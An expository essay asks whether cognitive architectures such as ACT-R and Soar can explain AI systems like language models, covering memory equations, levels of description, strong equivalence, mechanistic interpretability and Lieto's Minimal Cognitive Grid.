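# Can cognitive architectures explain AI systems?

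## What a cognitive architecture is and how it might explain an AI system

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed memory systems, processes and control that a mind uses for every task. Psychologists and AI researchers usually write such a theory as a program, so that they can run it and compare its behaviour with that of people. The two best-known architectures, ACT-R and Soar, have roots in the 1980s and are still in use. The question here is whether such theories can also explain what artificial systems do, including systems whose designers did not have the theories in mind.

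The question arises because engineers do not write the procedures that a large neural network follows. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs score well. Anyone with access to the network can then read every number and still not know how it gets from a question to an answer. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people, because they can record behaviour in detail but have to infer the mental procedures behind it. Some responded by building theories detailed enough to run as computer programs. That work may or may not carry over to machines, since a theory may fit people because of features of brains or human lives that no network shares.

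### The architecture and the model

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as an agent's task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces. These parts are the same whatever the task, so the agent retrieves a multiplication fact and a street name from the same memory. Learning changes what that memory holds, but not whether it exists or how it connects to the other parts.

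A cognitive model is narrower than an architecture. It is an account of how people do one task, in a form that a computer can run. A modeller who works within an architecture adds the knowledge that the task requires and takes the rest from the architecture. For example, *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses ACT-R, which itself contains nothing about children or beliefs, to account for the mistakes that young children make about what one person thinks another person believes. It traces these mistakes to a strategy that suits the easier question of what one person believes.

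In practice, it is harder to separate an architecture from the agents that people build in it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 of an estimated 300 architectures in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, and they warn readers to distinguish the two. For instance, Rosie, an agent written in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, but Soar itself does not. They often could not tell from the publications whether a capability came from the architecture or from custom code, so they listed every capability that an architecture's agents had displayed. This matters for explanation because, if a program behaves as it does because of rules that someone added for a particular task, the architecture explains little of that behavior.

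Researchers also disagree about what counts as a cognitive architecture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that Laird excludes mere toolkits for building agents, and that Ron Sun, another architecture researcher, wants a psychological architecture to model both human behaviour and the processes underlying it. Most surveys define a cognitive architecture more loosely, as a blueprint for intelligence.

### ACT-R step by step

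The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational", mainly to model human thought. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a mind made of modules that work in parallel, each on its own kind of information. One module identifies objects in view, one controls the hands, one keeps track of the current goal, and one, the declarative memory, stores facts. Each module has at least one buffer, which can hold a single item called a chunk. A chunk is a short record with labelled fields, such as "number: 2, successor: 3".

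The rest of the system can access only the buffers. Declarative memory may hold thousands of facts, but a fact can't affect the next step until it is in the memory's buffer.

Rules determine the next step. Each rule has an "if" part, which lists what the buffers must contain, and a "then" part, which lists actions: change a chunk, clear a buffer, or send a request to a module. A central system compares the rules with the buffers, selects one that matches and carries out its actions. This cycle repeats about every 50 milliseconds. If several rules match, the system picks the one with the highest utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has worked before, with some random noise added. Anderson and colleagues compute utility as the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, times the value of the goal, minus the time needed to reach it. In the later version that Laird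 analyses, a reward updates the utility of all the rules that have fired since the previous reward.

Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, give a small example, a child who has just learned to count. Declarative memory contains facts about which number follows which. Suppose that the goal buffer holds the current number, 2, and the memory's buffer holds the fact that 3 follows 2. A single rule does the counting:

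- If the current number is X, and the retrieved fact is that Y follows X,
- then change the current number to Y, and ask the memory what follows Y.

The rule fires and the current number becomes 3. The rule can't fire again until the fact that 4 follows 3 is retrieved from memory. So the child counts by alternating between applying this one rule and retrieving a fact from memory. The modeller supplied the number facts and the rule, and ACT-R supplied the buffers, the cycle and the retrieval. How fast the child counts and where the child gets stuck depend largely on retrieval, which ACT-R describes with equations.

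Every chunk has an activation, which governs how likely the memory is to retrieve it and how quickly. The part that depends on the chunk's history is its base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times, in seconds, since each of the n occasions on which the person met the fact, and d is the rate of decay, with a default of 0.5. An occasion, as Dotlačil and de Haan (2021), in *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, explain, is either the first learning of the fact or any later successful recall, so remembering something makes it easier to remember again. The probability of retrieval is then

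P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − B) / s))

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. Strictly, the formula takes total activation, which includes a contribution from the current context, and B can stand in for it only where the context adds nothing. The threshold varies a good deal from model to model. The value of −1.5 below is just for illustration.

If someone encountered a fact once, 100 seconds ago, its base-level activation B is ln(100^(−0.5)), or −2.30. This is well below the threshold, and the chance of recall is about 12%. If the person encountered it again 10 seconds ago, the two terms in the sum are 0.32 and 0.10, B rises to −0.88, and the chance of recall is about 83%. Most of the gain comes from recency, since a single encounter 10 seconds ago would give a 71% chance.

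| When the person met the fact | B | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds ago | −2.30 | 12% |
| 10 seconds ago | −1.15 | 71% |
| 100 and 10 seconds ago | −0.88 | 83% |
| 20 and 10 seconds ago | −0.62 | 90% |

*An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (Stocco, Rice and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for this equation beyond its fit to data. Keeping memories available takes resources, so an efficient memory would favour the ones its owner is most likely to need, and activation estimates the logarithm of the odds of need. Anderson and Lael Schooler had found, in newspaper headlines, email and speech addressed to children, that the chance of meeting the same word or sender again falls with time as a power function, the same form as the decay in the equation.

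The last row of the table shows where the equation fails. It gives a higher chance of recall when the two meetings are close together, but with the time since the second meeting held constant, people remember better when the gap between the two was longer. Fixing this required a change to the theory, which Stocco and colleagues describe. Each occasion gets its own rate of decay, and that rate is higher if the memory was already very active at the time. The revised equation has fitted a range of results and has helped to work out good schedules for practice.

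Context affects a chunk's activation through association. Each element of the current goal passes activation to the chunks that contain it, and the more chunks contain it, the less each one receives. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and some in three. Participants were slower to recognise sentences whose people and places appeared in more sentences, and became faster with practice. ACT-R's predictions correlated with the recognition times at .986. The modellers estimated two numbers from these data, but these only converted activation into milliseconds and did not affect the correlation.

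Other predictions come from the way the parts fit together. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues discuss, participants learned to answer a tone by speaking and a visual position by pressing a key. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds on average when done separately, and 456 and 283 when done together. ACT-R can explain why the tasks barely slowed each other, even though it allows only one rule to fire at a time. In the model, the tone takes longer to detect, so the two tasks seldom need the central rule system at the same moment. The theory predicts at most 50 milliseconds of interference between two such well-practised tasks, the length of one cycle, and a later study found interference within that limit. An architecture can give this kind of explanation, unlike a curve fitted to the data, but the explanation depends entirely on people having something like the one-rule bottleneck.

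Anyone who wants to apply ACT-R to a new kind of system must choose a version of it. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) found that one text defines the decay rate as a constant, while another defines it as varying with each learning event. Gall and Frühwirth complain that ACT-R has many implementations, full of technical artefacts, and no formal definition of the underlying rule system. Variants keep appearing. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026), for example, extends a relative of ACT-R and uses a default decay of 0.35 for items in working memory. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) reports dozens of parameters beyond the most widely used ones. These problems don't discredit ACT-R, but they leave researchers room to adjust it.

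### Soar and the global workspace

Allen Newell argued that psychology needed a single theory of the whole mind, and in 1990 he put Soar forward as his best hypothesis about what that theory would look like. Laird, who has continued the work, says its main aim is to build general AI agents, with models of people second. Soar selects an operator, a unit of action that several rules together propose, evaluate and apply, whereas ACT-R selects a single rule. If Soar has no operator to propose, or has two and no knowledge that favours either, it registers an impasse and opens a substate, in which it uses the same cycle of choosing operators until the impasse is resolved. A learning process then combines the steps into a new rule, which applies directly the next time a similar situation comes up, so no impasse occurs. Soar also has a long-term semantic memory for general knowledge and a long-term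 episodic memory for snapshots of past situations. Its working memory has no size limit, and Laird observes that this makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory. To model closely how people acquire skills, his group had to alter Soar so that it learns a rule several times before using it.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is a less detailed theory of the human mind. It describes the mind as many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or parsing speech, that run at the same time and mostly outside awareness. These processes share information through a limited central store called the workspace. Items compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts whatever gets in to all the processes at once. For example, someone who hears their own name across a noisy room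 can turn towards the sound, remember it later and remark on it, because it has become available to the processes responsible for each of these actions. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace at that moment. ACT-R's buffers similarly limit how much information can pass between modules, but a central rule system reads the buffers and sends requests to particular modules instead of broadcasting to all of them.

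Global workspace theory specifies an organisation but leaves open how to program it. It has no standard equation for the competition and no standard rule language. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore list it among "philosophical architectures" and exclude it from their 84 architectures, though they include LIDA, ARCADIA and other programs that it influenced. Quite different programs could have a global workspace, and a trained network could conceivably have one too.

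### Three relations to an AI system

An AI system may have been built from a cognitive architecture. Agents written in Soar are a clear example, and someone who wants to know why such an agent stopped to deliberate can look up the impasse. Other systems take only part of their design from an architecture. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a memory for language-model systems in which an item's score rises with the number of successful uses and falls with elapsed time. It keeps one count and one elapsed time for each item, whereas ACT-R keeps a record of every use, and it adds terms for such things as the authority of the source. The paper presents the result as an engineering approximation and doesn't claim cognitive equivalence. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) follows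 ACT-R more closely, representing each user interaction as a chunk and applying ACT-R's own activation equation. ACT-R can help explain why either system ranks one stored item above another, but it doesn't follow that ACT-R explains what a language model then does with the item, because that part of the system doesn't come from ACT-R.

A second possibility is to fit the architecture to the behaviour of a finished system. Psychologists often do this with people, writing a model of the task and adjusting parameters such as decay and noise until the model's responses resemble the recorded ones. The 2024 primer on likelihood teaches a disciplined way to do this, which favours the parameter values that make the observed responses most probable. The same calculation could be applied to a language model. One could give it a list of facts, test it at intervals, and estimate its decay parameter, d.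 It is less clear whether the estimate would describe anything in the network, since a language model may well contain nothing that fades as seconds pass.

Researchers can also look inside a trained system for the organisation that the theory describes. They would have to identify its parts, establish what each does and how they affect one another, and then change one part to see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Global workspace theory suits this approach because its claims are about organisation, and some researchers have begun to look for a workspace in language models.

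### Levels of description, and what counts as explaining

Two people who agree on all of the above could still disagree about whether ACT-R explains a given machine, because they have different levels of description in mind. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. In ACT-R's account, memory estimates how likely each item is to be needed, and it does this by adding up traces that decay with time. The hardware is the brain, where Stocco and colleagues assign the formation of new memories to the hippocampus and long-term storage mostly to the cortex.

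The levels can come apart. A machine might estimate the same odds of need by some procedure in which no trace decays, or follow ACT-R's exact procedure on silicon. ACT-R and Soar make their most distinctive claims about procedure. So the claim that ACT-R explains a language model could mean that both go through the same steps, or only that both have found a solution to the same problem, which is much easier to believe and tells an engineer much less. (Presumably nobody means that the network has a hippocampus.)

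People can also disagree about what an explanation is. On an objective account, whether a theory explains something depends only on the theory and the facts. If nothing in a language model decays as ACT-R's memories do, ACT-R's decay does not explain the model's forgetting, even if someone finds the comparison helpful. On a pragmatic account, it also depends on the question, the audience and the purpose. An ACT-R model might explain a chatbot's mistake to a teacher who wants to know which facts to repeat, but not to an engineer who wants to know what to change in the network.

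There are four main answers to whether cognitive architectures can explain AI systems. The first is yes, if the system is organised as the theory says. The second is yes without that condition, because a good theory of cognition applies generally, not only to humans. The third, pragmatic answer is that it depends on who asks and why. The fourth is no, because AI systems differ enough from people to need their own kind of explanation.

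## The case that the architecture must match the system's inner organisation

On the first of these answers, an explanation is a claim about how a system works, and it can be false even if all its predictions come true. Suppose two programs add whole numbers. One looks up 7 + 5 in a stored table, and the other starts at 7 and counts up five steps. They always give the same answers, so comparing their answers can't tell them apart. But it would still be wrong to say that the first program reached 12 by counting. If an engineer deleted the table's entry for 7 + 5, that program could no longer find the answer, which wouldn't happen if it counted.

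An ACT-R model that reproduces every mistake a language model makes in recalling a list does not explain those mistakes if nothing in the network works like ACT-R's memory. It may even predict the next mistake, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but an engineer who looked in the network for a decay rate to adjust would not find one.

### Same procedure, real parts

Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist and philosopher, made this demand precise. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same procedure. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a reply in a University of Southampton discussion archive, states that for strong equivalence the program must match exactly, including its internal states, but the hardware can differ.

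Strong equivalence depends on the architecture, because a procedure consists of steps and the architecture determines what counts as one step. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes the architecture as the source of the primitive operations from which people build algorithms. In ACT-R, retrieving a chunk is one such operation, and no rule can break it into smaller ones. A network without this operation can't run ACT-R's counting procedure, however closely its answers resemble a child's. But a network might have built the operation from smaller ones, as an ordinary computer does when it runs ACT-R, since its processor has no instruction for retrieving a chunk. So a network's wiring doesn't settle whether it has the operation, and researchers have to find out what training has built on top of that wiring.

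Strong equivalence may be too strict a standard. In *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, from the same archive, one participant objects that a chess program would then be a valid model of a human player only if it ran exactly the algorithm in that player's head, which would rule out most AI. The reply concedes that such programs could still serve as a first approximation. This concession matters because presumably no trained network matches ACT-R step for step, and a standard that every system fails can't separate good explanations from bad ones. A defender of the view can instead ask how much of the procedure matches, and which parts.

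It is also hard to know whether an architecture matches a system's inner organisation. Pylyshyn treated the time that a task takes as one clue. The program that counts should take longer over 7 + 5 than over 7 + 2, and the one with the table should not. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither timing nor people's reports of their own thinking can decide between rival computational models unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state. Research on mental procedures would then have to be done alongside research on the brain. This condition is hard to meet for people but easier for a neural network, because anyone with access can record and change every internal number. The strict view may therefore be more workable for machines than for the minds it was meant for.

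The philosopher Robert Cummins described how to analyse a capacity into simpler capacities, and those into simpler ones still. Long multiplication, for example, breaks down into multiplying single digits, adding and carrying. According to AU Press' *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, cognitive psychologists draw this breakdown as a flow diagram in which each function passes its results to the next, and they stop the analysis at operations that the architecture provides.

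The philosopher Carl Craver holds that a model explains a system only if it describes a real mechanism, since a flow diagram may correspond to nothing in the system. In a 2011 paper, he and David Kaplan required that a model's variables correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities and properties, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those components. For ACT-R to explain a network by this standard, one part of the network would have to store facts and another hold the fact currently in use, and changing the first would have to change what reaches the second. The mapping can be partial, but it must include the parts of the model that the explanation relies on.

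### Constraints from above and below

In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) apply this way of thinking to trust in AI. A bank that scores loan applications with an opaque system needs to predict whether the system will treat women and men equally. A carmaker whose vision system misses cyclists needs to know what to change. An explanation should therefore predict how the system will behave in general and identify something inside it that an engineer can alter with predictable results. Budding and Zednik argue that the usual methods of explainable AI tend to do one of these but not the other.

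Top-down methods resemble experimental psychology because they start from a system's behaviour and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to it. One such method, LIME, makes many small changes to a single input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model that holds only near that input. The user can then see which features mattered to that one decision. Another method trains a decision tree on the inputs and outputs of the whole system. Both work even if the owner keeps the system's insides secret. But the surrogate's structure is not guaranteed to match the system's. An engineer might conclude from a surrogate that a network recognises cats by their pointy ears when it uses something else, and would then not know what to change in the network to correct it.

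Bottom-up methods resemble neuroscience. In feature optimisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2017, researchers pick a node or layer in a vision network and search for the synthetic image that activates it most. Olah's group found nodes that respond to curves, and groups of nodes that respond to dogs' heads. An engineer could suppress or strengthen these. But a node that responds to pointy ears may play no part in classifying an image as a cat, and a catalogue of such nodes gives little idea of how they interact or how the whole network will behave in a street full of cyclists.

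Budding and Zednik propose building cognitive models of AI systems, which describe the process that leads from input to output. Such a model must reproduce the system's behaviour, and its parts must have counterparts in the network. They think two methods already meet this standard, whether or not their inventors had cognitive science in mind.

The first is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures inside a trained network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues isolated one component of next-word prediction, the ability to learn from earlier parts of the same text. They then built the smallest network that had this ability and found what they call induction heads. When a word appears a second time, an induction head finds its first occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If a story has mentioned "Anselm Okafor" once, the next "Anselm" makes "Okafor"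 more likely. The researchers also found induction heads in a large language model, and when they disabled these heads, the model's ability to learn from the text dropped sharply. This work applies Cummins's analysis and identifies parts that Craver would accept.

The second method, causal abstraction, tests a guess about how a network computes its output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it on a network that adds three numbers. One guess is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researchers write this as a small causal model, with a variable S for the first sum, and search the network for a place that plays the role of S. To test a candidate, they can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, and copy the activity at that place from the second run into the first. If the place carries S, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.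 A surrogate that only fits the outputs gives no reason to expect 12.

Budding and Zednik admit that both methods may face difficulties. A behaviour may involve so many layers that no simple part is responsible for it, and disabling an induction head could damage other abilities. Nobody knows how many causal models one would have to try for something as complex as next-word prediction. Their argument also has a gap. They fault bottom-up methods for failing to predict overall behaviour, but induction heads account for one component of one ability, and a bank could know all about them and still not know how the system will treat women. The two methods show that a model can satisfy both constraints for a small piece of behaviour, but Budding and Zednik's argument about trust requires much more than that.

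### Does the argument support architectures made for people?

None of this requires ACT-R. Researchers found the induction head by examining the components of a small network, and the procedure for adding three numbers is ordinary arithmetic. Budding and Zednik say their argument works even if AI does not closely resemble human or animal intelligence. It relies on a similarity between the two sciences, which both have to explain complicated systems that learn. Their argument therefore supports using cognitive models, but the right cognitive model of a network could be quite unlike any theory of the human mind.

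A cognitive architecture might still help to find that model, because causal abstraction can't begin until someone proposes a procedure to look for. Budding and Zednik recommend a strategy that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called "tools to theories", which takes an algorithm that already works in engineering as a first guess about a mental process. ACT-R and Soar could also provide starting points, since both contain many detailed guesses about how memory and choice might work. In a student thesis, *Black-box systems, multi-level explanation, and cognitive architectures*, Lam (2020) argues that understanding a black-box system means joining several partial explanations, and that research on cognitive architectures offers some inspiration for joining them. For example, separate accounts of induction heads and arithmetic leave open whether the two share a memory, which is the sort of thing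 an architecture is meant to specify.

In both uses the architecture supplies a hypothesis that still has to pass the test. The test is harder for an architecture than for a model of one task, because an architecture is supposed to stay the same across tasks. Finding a place in a network that works like ACT-R's memory buffer while the network counts would support an ACT-R model of counting. To show that the network has ACT-R's architecture, researchers would have to find the same place holding retrieved facts when the network answers a geography question or follows a recipe. Copying in a different fact would also have to change the result each time as ACT-R predicts. Global workspace theory makes less detailed claims, so a network could satisfy them more easily.

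### Lieto's grid

Strong equivalence is all or nothing, but the cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto prefers a scale from functional to structural design. A functionally designed system gets the right result by whatever means work, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A structurally designed system also copies the mechanisms of the natural one, to some degree. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) places the vast majority of current AI, including language models, towards the functional end. As Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener wrote in 1945, the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, so nothing reaches the structural end.

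Lieto mainly wants to know what machines can teach us about people. But a mismatch of mechanisms also prevents us from using theories of people to explain machines. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) discusses the ascription fallacy, the error of explaining a machine's human-like output with the theory that explains the same output in people, although the mechanisms differ.

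Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid rates a system on three things. The functional/structural ratio reflects how many mechanisms from the relevant psychological theory the system has. Generality is the range of abilities it covers. Performance match is how closely its accuracy, errors and response times resemble people's. The functional/structural ratio gets half the weight in the overall score, which Da Pelo and colleagues justify with Kaplan and Craver's rule.

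Da Pelo and colleagues apply the grid to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues made by further training Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain over ten million human choices. The test case is a game in which the player first picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the other one. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the odds for each alien drift slowly. Da Pelo and colleagues derive four requirements from research on how people learn such games and mark each as present or absent.

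| Requirement | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its estimates after each reward | 1/3 | 0 |
| Plans by combining the odds of reaching each planet with the value of being there | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps the first choice in memory until the reward arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
| Has a memory limited to a few items | 1/6 | 0 |

The weighted total, S, is 1/6, or 0.17. The grid converts this into a ratio of functional to structural design, (1 − S) / (S + 0.01), and then back to a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves it at about 0.17. Centaur gets 0.37 for generality, since it covers three of four cognitive domains and has no senses or limbs. It gets 0.96 for performance match, without response times. (Centaur actually predicts people's choices slightly better than the learning model that serves as the baseline, but the formula counts any difference as a departure from human performance.) The overall score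 is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The low score for structure is open to doubt. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur zero for planning because it computes each choice in a single pass, with no explicit representation of where the rockets tend to go. They accept that its choices are consistent with planning, but count this as imitating planning. Yet training could have produced a representation of those odds that nobody designed. An experiment like the one with the three numbers could test this, but they don't report one. The zero for learning is open to similar doubt. Centaur's weights stay fixed during the game, but its internal activity changes as the record of past rewards grows, and something in that activity might work as a running estimate.

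Donvito and Lieto score language models on analogy and metaphor from their design and behaviour, without examining the networks' internal workings. They give the models 0.109 for structure, compared with 0.606 for the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements a psychological theory of analogy. The models' only structural point is for drawing new inferences from an analogy. Donvito and Lieto say that the models lack this mechanism as the theory defines it, but award the point because the models behave as if they had it. A strict marker would have withheld the point, though examining the networks might have justified a higher score.

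The ranking also depends on the weights. If all three dimensions count equally, and sensory and motor ability is one domain among five, language models score 0.496, ahead of the 0.440 for a metaphor program that its designers based on a psychological theory. Donvito and Lieto take this as a sign that equal weights suit the grid's purpose less well. That is reasonable if explanation depends on structure, but then the overall score can't be evidence that it does. The most useful part of the grid is its first column, which lists the mechanisms to look for, and it would serve the strict view better if people filled it in by looking for those mechanisms in each system.

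### Systems built to an architecture

If engineers build a system to an architecture, they know in advance that the two match. In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues propose making AI explainable this way. They doubt that post hoc methods can explain why a black box did what it did, so they build agents that reason with explicit knowledge. In their demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The ground vehicle translates the request into a formal language and puts a search plan on its agenda. Before it can carry out the plan, it needs the object's type, its appearance and the place where Danny last saw it. It has only the first, so it asks him for the other two.

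Panels on the screen show these steps as they happen. A user who wonders why the robot asked where Danny last saw the keys can look at the agenda and find the unmet precondition. This is the actual reason for the question, because the same agenda drives the robot. One panel shows the robot's "thoughts" in English, but the robot reasons in a formal language, so the panel is only as accurate as the translation. The paper describes a demonstration and reports no test of whether users understood or trusted the robots more.

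The panels leave out whatever the designers implemented with machine learning, such as the processes that drive the robots' movements. Nirenburg and colleagues do this on purpose, because they hold that generative AI is unexplainable and will remain so. They use language models only for tasks that need no explanation or where a mistake would not make the agent unreliable. The work on induction heads suggests that "will remain so" is too strong. Still, the explanation covers exactly the part of the system that follows the architecture.

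Many newer agents put a language model at the centre of the reasoning, which Nirenburg and colleagues would not do. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, describes such agents in terms taken largely from Soar and its relatives. An agent has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for past events, general facts and skills. Some of its actions affect the outside world, and others are internal, such as retrieving a memory, reasoning, or storing something new. In each cycle of its decision loop, the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

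Suppose an agent of this kind has to find Danny's keys. Its program retrieves a note that he usually drops them in the kitchen and adds the note to the text it sends to the language model. The model proposes searching the kitchen or the hallway and, when the program prompts it for ratings, gives the kitchen 8 and the hallway 3. The agent searches the kitchen first because the kitchen has the higher rating and the program always picks the highest-rated option. This is a true explanation in terms of the architecture, and anyone can check it in the program's log.

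The architecture cannot explain why the kitchen got an 8. Sumers and colleagues count the language model's weights as part of the agent's memory for skills, alongside the code that programmers wrote, so the whole network sits inside one box of the diagram. An engineer could replace it with a different network without changing any other memory or any step of the loop. If the new agent searched the hallway first, the architecture could not explain the difference, because it is the same in both agents. It could explain a difference caused by removing the note and keeping the network.

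The log records that the program sent the note, but this doesn't show that the note affected the rating. The network might have rated the kitchen highly anyway, because so many people in its training text leave their keys there. If the network also writes out its reasons and mentions the note, those reasons are another output that needs explaining. To test whether the note mattered, an engineer would have to delete it, run the network again and see whether the kitchen still gets an 8.

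## The case that a general theory of cognition covers machines too

Physicists assume that the laws of motion apply to a new machine without taking it apart to check, because the same laws have already explained so much else. On the second answer, a good enough theory of cognition would likewise explain what an AI system does because it explains memory and problem-solving in general. Nobody would first have to match the theory's parts to parts of the network.

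### Why Newell wanted one theory for many tasks

The demand for a general theory began as a complaint about experimental psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on the papers of a symposium, which he admired but could not fit together. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and then explored in one experiment after another. He also listed 24 either-or questions that they hoped to settle this way, such as whether people forget because memories decay or because memories interfere with one another. The title refers to the parlour game in which a player finds the answer by asking yes-or-no questions, but the psychologists' experiments never seemed to settle their questions for good.

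One of Newell's examples concerns people who hear three items in the left ear while hearing three others in the right. They find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all those from the other than to report them in the pairs in which they arrived. Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Eighteen years and some hundreds of papers later, a new article attributed it to how long each item waits in a decaying memory. Newell was confident that the new article would not settle the matter either.

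Newell blamed this partly on the fact that people can do the same task by different methods. To work out which method someone is using, a psychologist has to know the person's goal, the task and the fixed structure of the person's mind. Without an account of that structure, critics can always suggest another method that would have produced the same data. Newell's main example was the model of memory that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968. It described the memory stores precisely but didn't specify the order in which a person would use them, so each task needed a separate model.

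Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write programs complete enough to perform the task they were studying, or study one complex task, such as chess, from every side. Or they could build a single program that took the instructions for many small laboratory tasks and carried them all out. This last idea became the programme of cognitive architectures. *Anatomy of a Task* refers to a theory that describes a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior", and traces the idea to Newell's 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Newell's reason was that a person has only one mind. "It is one mind that minds them all," he wrote, so what psychologists learn from one task should limit what they can say about the next.

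Herbert Simon, Newell's longtime collaborator, preferred middle-range theories. He thought that programs for single tasks were enough, and that general principles could emerge from comparing the ones that worked. For instance, he and William Chase had a theory of how chess masters perceive a position, which was implemented in a simulation. Newell thought it came closest to his first remedy, but he noted that it did not yet explain why masters play better, and that its control processes were not drawn from a theory of the mind. A defender of Simon can reply that a sound theory of chess perception is worth having now, while a theory of the whole mind may be wrong throughout. Research on neural networks has so far more or less followed Simon's approach, with separate accounts of induction heads and of arithmetic.

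### Explaining by unifying

In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an account of explanation that suits Newell's side. According to Kitcher, scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. Newton's theory explains a great deal because one kind of derivation covers falling stones, tides and the orbit of the moon.

ACT-R's memory equations provide a pattern of this sort, since the same derivation gives the chance of recalling a street name or a multiplication fact, with only the times changed. A psychologist with separate theories of memory for street names and multiplication facts would need two patterns to reach the same conclusions. So ACT-R explains more by Kitcher's standard, as long as the conclusions are true.

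This account seems to extend to machines. If the derivation also gave the right chances of recall for a language model, it would cover more facts without any new pattern, and that alone would count in its favour. But a derivation explains something only if its premises are true. If it starts from the decaying trace of a fact in the network, the network must contain such a trace, and researchers still have to check whether it does.

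Kitcher also saw that unification can be too easy. "It happened because God willed it" fits every event but explains none, because the pattern doesn't limit what one can put into it. He therefore asked for patterns that are stringent as well as few.

### Many tasks and many kinds of system

A cognitive architecture can be general in two senses that are easy to confuse. It can be general over tasks, accounting for many things that one kind of mind does, or general over systems, accounting for different kinds of minds. Newell argues for generality over tasks. The same person counts, drives and gossips, so a mechanism that serves one of these activities is available for the others. This argument gives no reason to think that a person and a language model share mechanisms, because they are separate systems.

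Evidence that a theory fits human cognition doesn't show that it covers machines. Suppose ACT-R fits how people perform fifty tasks, with the same settings throughout. Anything that remembers and decides may need ACT-R's organisation, or evolution may have happened to give people this organisation when others would have worked as well. Both hypotheses predict all fifty successes, so neither these successes nor more of the same kind can favour one over the other. Similarly, a theory of the human heart may hold during sleep, exercise and fever and still be no guide to the octopus, which has three hearts. Some of the requirements Newell set for a unified theory in 1990 also give reason to doubt that it would extend to machines. He wanted the theory to be compatible with a mind that arose by evolution and grew from an embryo, and this doesn't describe a language model.

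Working agents written in Soar support this case a little, because they show that Soar's organisation is sufficient for some intelligent behaviour in a machine. They don't show that a machine of another design must have the same organisation.

A better argument starts from the problem that a system has to solve. Anderson and Schooler found that in newspapers and email, the odds that an item will come up again fall with the time since it last appeared. Any memory that handles this material faces those odds, human or machine. This gives some reason, independent of how brains work, to expect a well-trained machine to favour recent and frequent items. However, the argument applies only at Marr's top level, the problem being solved, and doesn't establish what procedure the machine uses. Training on human writing might also give a network some human procedures, but researchers would have to check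 each network.

### The Common Model of Cognition

*A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, is the best-known proposal for a theory that covers both people and machines. Researchers now call its model the Common Model of Cognition. It describes what the three believed ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture, Sigma, have in common. A working memory connects perception, movement and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. In each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in people, the memory for skills selects a single action. Complex behaviour consists of a sequence of these cycles.

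Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom propose the Common Model for "humanlike minds", which they define as computational entities whose structures and processes are substantially similar to those of human cognition. An artificial system can qualify, but only if it is organised in roughly the right way. Anyone applying the Common Model to a language model would therefore first have to show that the language model is humanlike in this sense, which the strict view also requires.

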